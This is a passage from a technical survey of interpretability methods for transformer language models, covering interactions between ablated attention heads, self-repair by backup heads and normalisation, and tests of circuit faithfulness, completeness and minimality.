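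The joint effect of three components is the sum of their three single scores, three pairwise interaction terms and one interaction term for all three together. A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 interaction terms, which is 1,013 for ten heads and about 67 million for the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit. Single-component scores include none of these terms, so they need not predict the effect of ablating the whole set.

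In the indirect object circuit, each of the four S-inhibition heads had a negative cross-interaction with each of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. This fits a chain of AND gates in which the earlier heads detect the repeated name and the S-inhibition heads pass the signal on. The strongest interaction, between heads 5.5 and 8.6, was −0.503. The separate scores of these two heads add up to 2.296, but corrupting both lowers the logit difference by only about 1.79, because each head contributes less once the other is corrupted.

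Testing components one at a time can also understate their combined effect. In the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of GPT-2 small's early MLP blocks with their averages over corrupted prompts. Replacing the second block's output (MLP1) lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and replacing the third's (MLP2) lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found a larger gap in the same model for the three name mover heads and their eight backups. The eleven separate effects on the logit difference added up to 0.67, but the joint effect was 1.30. For eleven randomly chosen heads, the joint effect was close to the sum of the separate effects.

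A larger set doesn't even need to have a larger effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted three sets of heads in GPT-2 small on their 1,000 prompt pairs:

| Heads set to their corrupted activations | Average fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Corrupting all the heads did less damage than corrupting only the circuit, both on average and on 860 of the individual prompt pairs. When the circuit is intact, corrupting the 118 other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they support the right answer. When the circuit is already corrupted, corrupting them raises the logit difference by about 1.1, so they push the model towards the wrong name. Whether these heads are helpful or harmful therefore depends on the state of the circuit.

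### Changing the prompts or the direction of the patch

Choosing more similar prompts can reduce interactions, but it also changes what the experiment can find. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names instead of using unrelated ones, the noising and denoising rankings almost agreed, but all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26 in the noising ranking. Both prompts in such a pair contain a repeated name, so patching doesn't remove the repetition that these heads detect.

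Ranking heads by denoising removes the interaction from the score but misses other heads. The denoising top 26 contained only one of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, while the noising top 26 contained all nine. However, noising ranked the four backup heads that most resemble name movers between 15 and 128, while denoising ranked them between 4 and 12. Each ranking therefore misses part of a circuit that researchers already knew from other experiments.

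Calculating both scores takes about twice as many runs as calculating one, and calculating the interaction then requires no more runs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. If the two scores agree, the component's effect was about the same in both contexts, but if they differ, the researcher should report the context along with the score. This check doesn't identify which other components are responsible, and the only certain way to find out is to test every combination.

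### Pairwise and Shapley-style scores

Testing every pair of components is more practical than testing every combination, but it still takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and each pair needs its own run on every prompt pair. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and more than 500,000 pairs.

Pairwise scores can also miss an interaction completely. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three binary inputs and an output that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Replacing any one input with a random bit makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other two inputs are. Some pairwise measures therefore assign zero to every pair. Others divide the three-way effect among the pairs and give each a score of +1/4 or −1/4, which looks like a weak relationship between two inputs. The proof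 also covers other cases where the only interactions involve three or more inputs.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, gives each component one score that takes every combination into account. Start with all the components corrupted and restore them one at a time in a random order. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output at the moment it is restored, over all possible orders. In a model with two heads, a head restored first contributes its denoising score and a head restored second contributes its noising score, so the Shapley value is the average of the two:

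| Model output | Denoising score of a | Noising score of a | Shapley value of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a × b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shapley values average a component's effect over every order in which the components could be added. They identify the members of both AND and OR gates, and they add up to the total effect. But a head that has a substitute can get the same Shapley value as one that needs a partner, so a researcher cannot predict from the value alone what removing the head will do.

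Calculating Shapley values exactly for N heads requires 2ᴺ evaluations, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for the heads of GPT-2 small. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) therefore sample random orders, removing heads one at a time and stopping once fewer than half remain. Stopping early saves computation but favours contexts in which most of the model is intact, which moves the result closer to an ordinary ablation score. They also stop sampling a head once they are confident that it is not harmful. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) similarly stops sampling a head when the sign of its value is clear. Both rules are better suited to deciding which heads to keep than to measuring each head's importance.

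*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses another shortcut, which adds half of each pairwise interaction to a head's individual effect and ignores interactions among three or more heads. This is exact for the two-head model above, but it can miss interactions like the one in Aghilar and colleagues' three-input example.

Aghilar and colleagues propose to replace the single score with three. They measure how much a component contributes in every context and record its smallest contribution, its largest, and its contribution when it is the only one present:

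unique part = smallest contribution

redundant part = contribution alone − smallest contribution

synergistic part = largest contribution − contribution alone

For head a, the three parts are (0, 1, 0) for min(1, a + b), (0, 0, 1) for a × b, and (1, 0, 0) for a + b, so this method separates the cases that the Shapley value combines. However, the smallest and largest contributions each come from a single context, so a researcher who samples only some contexts may miss them.

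Aghilar and colleagues applied the same approach to pairs among ten heads of the indirect object circuit, testing all 1,024 subsets. Induction and S-inhibition heads had the strongest synergy (0.383) and almost no redundancy (0.003). This agrees with the negative cross-interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found between the same groups. The duplicate token head and the induction head had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, so they appear to be alternative sources of the same signal. Each additional head doubles the number of subsets, so testing every subset of all 26 heads would require about 67 million tests.

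### Searching for sets of components

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, train a program called JuntaLearner to find sets of attention heads with large joint effects without testing every set. The program gives each head an adjustable number that controls how likely that head is to be chosen. At each step it draws several sets of heads, corrupts each set on the clean prompt and measures the fall in the logit difference. It then uses gradients to raise the number for each head in the sets with large effects. The sets shrink during training, for instance from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 in GPT-2 small. Large sets can reveal heads that matter only in combination, and smaller ones help separate the important heads from the rest.

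The program can also hold some later heads, called witnesses, at their clean activations while it corrupts a set of components, so that the witnesses cannot compensate. In the indirect object circuit, ordinary noising gave the name movers a score of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. With witnesses, the scores were 1.16 and 0.60, which ranked the name movers above their backups. Holding more later components fixed also brings the score closer to measuring a direct effect.

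The researchers tested the program on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used three measures:

- Kill is the fall in the logit difference when they corrupt the chosen heads, as a share of the fall when they corrupt every head.
- Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when they corrupt all the other heads.
- Net is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks.

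Each result in the table is an average over circuits of different sizes, with extra weight on small circuits. Values above 1, which can occur because corrupting a circuit can do more damage than corrupting every head, count as 1.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
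| Exact noising of single heads, ranked by signed score | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact noising of single heads, ranked by absolute score | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, ranked by signed score | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG, ranked by signed score | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, the search was at most 0.01 better on average than exact scores for single heads. Keeping the sign of those scores made a much bigger difference than accounting for interactions. The first row looks better partly because the researchers picked the settings that gave the highest result in each case. JuntaLearner had a clearer advantage in the least favourable case for net, where it scored 0.21 and signed noising scored 0.12.

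Other comparisons in *Slaying the Hydra* support using sets more than using witnesses. Starting with large sets and shrinking them gave better estimated results than training on single heads throughout, on all three measures in all three models. Holding every available witness fixed made all three measures worse in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved net but reduced kill and faithfulness.

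JuntaLearner's running time depends on the number of training steps, not the number of heads. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14–16 minutes and exact noising took 97 minutes. In the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than exact noising. Speed in large models is therefore the strongest reason to use JuntaLearner at present.

The best set of edges also depends on whether the goal is to preserve a behaviour or destroy it. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest set that preserves the behaviour contains every edge of each AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every edge of each OR gate but only one edge of each AND gate. Both sets contain all the edges whose effects add up. A search that maximises the damage from corrupting a set, as JuntaLearner normally does, may therefore find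 a different circuit from a search for a set that preserves the behaviour.

### A case where effects nearly add up

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found little sign of interaction between groups of heads involved in contextual entrainment. Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to repeat words from earlier in the prompt even when they don't answer the question. For example, in the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence makes "Tokyo" a more likely continuation. They looked for heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal makes the model favour the right answer again, using 19 types of relation such as countries and capitals or objects and colours.

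For each type of relation, they formed three groups of heads with no members in common. The first was useful for all types, the second for a family of similar types, and the third for that type alone. They zero-ablated different combinations of the groups and fitted an additive model to the rise in the right answer's logit relative to the distracting one:

rise = constant + 2.936 (if the general group is ablated) + 1.009 (family group) + 1.159 (specific group)

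The model without interaction terms explained 57.2% of the variance. Adding terms for every interaction between the groups raised this only to 57.8%, and the predictions of the two models had a correlation of 0.995. Adding the separate effects of two of these groups therefore gives a good approximation of the average effect of removing both.

The individual heads may still depend on each other. Zheng and Shi ablated each group as a whole, so two heads in the same group could be complete substitutes without affecting the fit. The interactions could also have opposite signs for different types of relation and cancel in the regression. Both models left more than 40% of the variance unexplained. Grouping heads doesn't always make their effects additive either. The indirect object circuit, for example, interacted strongly with the heads outside it. Before adding up the scores of several components,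 a researcher can ablate them together on the same prompts and compare the result with the sum, which takes only one more run per prompt.

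## Compensation by other components after an ablation

After an ablation, later components can make up for part of the damage. This effect, called self-repair, can result in a low importance score for a component that the intact model relies on.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare what a head contributes directly to the logit of the right next token with what happens to that logit after the ablation:

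self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5. Replacing its activation with one from unrelated text brings the direct effect to about 0, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. That 0.3 comes from changes in the direct effects of later heads and MLP blocks, or from the final normalisation. The same calculation works for a logit difference.

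Self-repair can also be negative. In the earlier example, head A contributed 2.0 directly, but deleting it lowered the logit difference by 2.5, so the self-repair is −2.5 − (−2.0) = −0.5. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the head. Repair and breakage can also partly cancel in the total. Here the MLP block's contribution rose by 0.6, while head B's fell by 1.1.

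Self-repair also differs from plain redundancy, where no other component has to change. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference. Ablating the first lowers the difference from 4 to 2, and the model still gives the right answer because the second head was already contributing enough. The self-repair is 0, but it would be 1 if the second head responded by raising its contribution from 2 to 3.

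### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues first noticed self-repair in 2022, in the backup name movers of GPT-2 small. The recent paper *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating the three name movers lowered the mean logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also holding the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response does sustain the behaviour.

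In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of their Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP blocks lowered the logit of the model's top answer in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation.

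For the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. Almost all of that response came from MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair results from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because this Chinchilla model was trained without it.

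McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to distinguish erasure from a true backup. An early component outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds its own output to x:

| Later component | Final output, intact | Final output with x set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: always adds −x | u − u = 0 | 0 |
| Backup: adds 0 if x = u, and u otherwise | u + 0 = u | 0 + u = u |

In both cases the early component has a direct effect of u and an ablation score of 0. With erasure, its contribution never affected the final output, whereas with a backup, it supplied the whole output until the ablation.

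### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced part of the compensation in GPT-2 small to negative name mover 10.7. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again, and suppressing it helps the model predict "war". When McDougall and colleagues removed everything except this mechanism from the head's output, 76.9% of the head's direct effect on ordinary web text remained. The head's role is therefore much broader than the indirect object task.

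A negative head and a backup head respond to the name movers in opposite ways, but both responses help the right answer once the name movers are gone:

| Head | When the name movers promote "Mary" | After their ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends more to "Mary" and lowers its logit | Attends less to "Mary" and lowers its logit less |
| Backup | Attends less to "Mary" and raises its logit little | Attends more to "Mary" and raises its logit more |

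To measure each head's share of the repair, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and recorded how the direct contribution of every later head changed:

share of self-repair = rise in the head's contribution / sum of the changes over all later heads

Suppose that after an ablation, a negative head rises from −1.2 to −0.6 and a backup head rises from 0.1 to 1.0. The total rise is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, and the negative head accounts for 0.6 / 1.5 = 40% of it. In GPT-2 small, the two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the total rise.

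It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues edited the signal that reaches them to remove the direction that raises the right name's logit. Most backup heads hardly changed, so they must use some other part of the name movers' output.

### Normalisation and erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda extended this work in 2024 from special tasks to ordinary text. They ablated individual heads in several families of models, using a million tokens of training text for the smaller ones. Many heads in the later layers showed partial self-repair, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism, and identified two that contribute.

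One is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the scale falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. For a head with no later components, the effect is:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The self-repair is 0.5 − 0.21 = 0.29, more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other head or MLP block has changed its output.

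The type of ablation affects how often this happens. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models and layers, they estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens. This figure is rough because they counted negative shares as 0% and shares above 100% as 100% before averaging.

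The other mechanism, anti-erasure, is the response that McGrath and colleagues saw in late MLP blocks. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the most active repairing neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens.

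Rushing and Nanda also suggest why models might have backups. If each layer improves on a running guess at the next token, several heads may be able to do the same job, with later heads doing it only when earlier ones have not. After an earlier head is ablated, a later one would then do the job instead. Backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text, which fits this idea. However, previous token and induction heads do not seem to have such backups.

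### Finding backups by conditional co-ablation

Backup heads get low scores from single ablations because they interact with the name movers, which are still working. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, therefore looks for heads that become more important once a known set of primary heads is gone. The researcher supplies the primary set and scores every other head in three steps:

1. Ablate the head in the intact model and measure the size of the change in output.
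2. Ablate the primary set, then ablate the head as well, and measure the size of the additional change.
3. Subtract the first size from the second.

In the toy model min(1, a + b), with a as the primary set, ablating b doesn't change the output while a is present but lowers it by 1 after a is ablated, so b scores 1. An irrelevant component has no effect in either case and scores 0. A component that always adds 1 to the output also scores 0, because ablating it has the same effect in both cases.

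The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across all tokens, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model. If an ablation raises every logit equally, the size is 0, since the probabilities stay the same. Researchers can use this measure without knowing the right answer.

The researchers used the three name movers as the primary set and ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small. The table gives each ranking's AUROC for separating the known backups from the other heads, where 0.5 is again random guessing:

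| Ranking | AUROC for the eight known backups |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The top of the ranking still contains false positives. Average precision is the share of known backups among all heads ranked at or above each known backup, averaged over the known backups. Conditional co-ablation had an average precision of 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best gradient-based score. A method that measures the change in each head's direct contribution to the two names' logits reached an even higher AUROC, 0.971, but it requires knowing the right and wrong answers.

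The result depends on which heads are ablated. The researchers tried 16 other sets of three heads that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their ablation caused. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUROC averaged only 0.40. After ablating the name movers, they also held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for randomly chosen heads.

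The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. In 12 further tests, the scores agreed with a direct measurement of each head's repair in 11 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, the method completed circuits for repeated text better than random heads did, but it beat the model's own next-strongest induction heads, a stricter comparison, in only five. The method also requires a researcher to know a primary set in advance.

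### Compensation as a fixed response

A backup head may switch on only when the primary heads are ablated, or it may always respond in proportion to their signal. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue for the second in their October 2026 preprint, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They claim that many later components already oppose the primary signal in the intact model, and that weakening the signal also weakens this opposition.

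To test this, they vary the signal in small steps on a dose scale. Take a pair of prompts with opposite right answers, such as a true statement and a false one. If a researcher replaces the component's activation with v, the dose is:

dose = 2 × (midpoint of the pair's activations − v) / (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, and the doses for the true statement are:

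| Replacement activation | Dose |
|---|---|
| 6, as in the intact model | +1 |
| 4, the midpoint | 0 |
| 2, from the false statement | −1 |
| 0, zero ablation | −2 |

Here zero ablation removes the signal and also pushes the neuron past its value on the opposite prompt. Mean ablation can also overshoot. If the mean over the whole dataset is 4, the dose is 0 for this pair but 2 × (3 − 4) / (−0.4) = 5 for a pair with activations of 3.2 and 2.8. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1.

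Their main experiment used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons supplied just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to several doses. At each dose, they gave a later unit the activation it had on the opposite statement and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right verdict. That reduction is the unit's contribution. Most of the units were single neurons, and the others were directions in the outputs of heads and MLP blocks. Between doses of −1 and +1, they describe the result with a straight line:

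contribution = own part + γ × dose

A unit with a negative γ opposes the core signal and is called a counterweight. A unit with a positive γ passes the signal on and is called a relay. For one neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B, the own part is −0.39 and γ is −0.40, so the neuron contributes −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at dose 0 and about 0 at dose −1. An ordinary ablation at dose 0 would show 0.40 of apparent repair, although the rule that determines the neuron's contribution has not changed.

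Under the formula, a unit can also look inactive in the intact model. For example, if its own part is 0.1 and γ is −0.1, it contributes 0 at dose +1 and 0.1 at dose 0.

Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Of the 81 that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). The researchers describe these 68 as following the law, but a nonzero γ shows only that a unit responds to the core, not that its response is linear. The evidence for linearity comes from doses of +½ and −½, which they left out when fitting the lines. The lines explained 65–91% of the variance at these doses, depending on the model. A slightly curved fit did better, and the responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The data therefore support a smooth, roughly proportional response within the normal range.

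### The test on GPT-2 and its limits

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on indirect object sentences in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. They tested ten heads in later layers, and seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had by far the most negative γ, at −0.89, while the other six ranged from −0.02 to −0.13. Of the three heads that didn't follow the law, two had no measurable response, and negative name mover 11.10 had a curved one. Its response became nearly straight when they controlled head 10.7 along with the core.

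The evidence is strongest for head 10.7, which was already known to oppose the name movers. The weaker results are less secure, because when the researchers left out the measurement from the intact model, two of the later heads no longer had a reliable γ and one head that the core cannot affect gained one.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backup heads became more active as the researchers removed more name movers, which also fits a proportional account. But Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out components that barely respond to the core in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation. Their main experiment covers one task at one token position. It is good evidence that some apparent repair is a response already present in the intact model, but it does not show that all self-repair works this way.

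Ahmad and colleagues also find a much smaller role for normalisation than Rushing and Nanda do. In the three neurons they checked, one in each of three models, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the neuron's contribution. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%, which is a share of an ablated head's direct effect on ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core signal with the opposite one, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. They agree that normalisation matters when a researcher deletes a component. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the researchers removed heads, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth when normalisation was held fixed, so normalisation cannot account for most of the backups' response in that circuit.

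### Reading a low ablation score

A low ablation score shows that the model can produce nearly the same output without the component, on the prompts and with the replacement used, but not that the component contributes little in the intact model. Researchers can quickly check its contribution by calculating its direct effect. If the direct effect is large and the score is low, they can look for later components whose contributions changed after the ablation. If a later component was cancelling the signal in the intact model, this suggests erasure, and the low score correctly reflects a small net contribution. If a later component instead starts to supply the answer, the score understates what the ablated component was doing.

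A component with a low direct effect and a low score may be irrelevant, or it may be an inactive backup for another component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that the two can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. To tell them apart, the researcher has to ablate each one together with the component it might replace.

Partial repair is often tolerable when the goal is to find circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually have far higher scores than the rest, so they may stay near the top even if repair greatly reduces their scores. Ablation is more likely to miss components near the cut-off and those that others replace almost completely, such as the name movers in GPT-2 small.

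## Testing high-scoring components as a set

An importance score comes from changing one component, but a circuit contains many, and their joint effect can differ from the sum of their individual scores. Researchers therefore also test the top-ranked components as a group, either by keeping them and ablating the rest of the model or by ablating them and keeping the rest.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

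Either test can start from the clean or the corrupted prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, therefore distinguish four designs:

| Prompt | Intervention | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt everything outside the circuit | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit's clean activations | The behaviour returns |
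| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Restore everything outside the circuit | The behaviour stays absent |

The top two designs both measure how well the circuit reproduces the model, but only the first confines the clean information to the circuit. In the second, components outside the circuit can read the restored activations and help produce the answer.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as a ratio:

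faithfulness = (Y(circuit) − Y(empty circuit)) / (Y(full model) − Y(empty circuit))

Y(circuit) is the output with everything outside the circuit ablated, and Y(empty circuit) is the output with every component ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, −2.5 for the empty circuit and 2.3 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then (2.3 − (−2.5)) / (3.5 − (−2.5)) = 4.8 / 6.0 = 0.80. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio that leaves out the empty circuit, which here gives 2.3 / 3.5 = 0.66.

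The best faithfulness value is 1, and a higher value means that the circuit exaggerates the behaviour. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit of learned features in Pythia-70M, on one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits for two types of temporarily ambiguous sentence reached only 0.07 and 0.23.

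A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour, and minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. The toy model min(1, a + b) shows why faithfulness guarantees neither. The set {a} has a faithfulness of 1, but ablating it leaves the output at 1 because b alone is enough to produce it, so the set is incomplete. The set {a, b} is complete, but removing either head alone changes nothing, so both would appear unnecessary in a test that removes one part at a time. Wang and colleagues introduced faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria for their indirect object circuit. Because of this problem, they searched over subsets of the circuit when they tested completeness and minimality.

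Researchers need to compare a circuit's faithfulness, and the damage from ablating it, with results for random sets of components of the same size. Larger sets tend to be more faithful, and the full model always scores 1. A faithfulness of 0.80 is impressive if random sets reach 0.10, but not if they reach 0.75. Minimality needs a different baseline because it measures whether each part of the circuit matters more than a part added at random.

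### Early evidence that the test affects the result

Three papers from 2024 showed how much these tests depend on details that researchers had treated as minor. Miller and colleagues reran the faithfulness test on the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, using node ablation with mean activations from prompts with unrelated names. Each change in the table affected the result:

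| Change to the test | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use activations from one corrupted prompt instead of the mean | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions at which the circuit's components act | Lower |
| Calculate the mean activations from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher |
| Average the ratios for each prompt instead of dividing the means | Much higher |

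The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis ablates edges and treats token positions separately. Its median was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

Miller and colleagues used a compiled model to show that the type of ablation partly determines which circuit is correct. The model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, so the circuit needs the edge only under zero ablation, which destroys the information. An earlier comparison of search methods had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, although the methods used resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the reference circuit and the search methods, and scored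 edges throughout, all three methods recovered the circuits of both compiled models perfectly.

There may therefore be no single correct faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should explain only which name the model outputs.

### Statistical tests against random circuits

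Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests on circuits of edges. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's performance is statistically independent of the full model's.
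- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

These tests covered two circuits in compiled models and four that researchers had found in trained ones. In the docstring task, a model predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
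| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the full model does better on each prompt, not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt therefore fails, but a circuit can pass if it scores slightly above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

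The more flexible tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This comparison is less demanding than the 90% figure suggests, because even a large random circuit can miss an essential edge. If 50 edges were essential and each had a 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all of them only about 0.5% of the time.

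Removing any of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set from the rest of the model. When the random sets could also include the circuit's own edges, the docstring circuit no longer passed this test. For the indirect object and greater-than circuits, corrupting the entire model did less damage than corrupting only the circuit, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found with attention heads. This did not happen under zero ablation. Damage from corruption alone is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

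Shi and colleagues could also remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

### Searching for inputs on which a circuit fails

A good average can hide failures on particular prompts. To find them, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit for all million pairs:

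| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Many of the indirect object circuit's worst failures involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active in those contexts. In seven of the ten worst docstring cases, the corrupted prompt was the same function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" although the clean prompt did not contain it. The greater-than circuit was the most robust, and its top answer matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases.

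These numbers come from a harsher test than the original one. A corrupted prompt could differ from the clean one in its place and object as well as its names, so the ablation removed more information than the circuit's discoverers had intended. The failures still occurred on ordinary sentences from the task. Finding such cases takes far fewer than a million independent samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being an upper bound on the true 99th percentile.

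### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Differences between tests also made it hard to compare scoring methods, because each paper evaluated its method in its own way. The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, fixes the prompts, the corrupted partners and the measures. It has four tasks:

- indirect object identification
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
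- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer in the prompt
- school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a hard set

Mueller and colleagues test GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each only on tasks it can do, so they test GPT-2 small only on the indirect-object task. Researchers who submit a circuit cannot see the final test set, which for the indirect-object task contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

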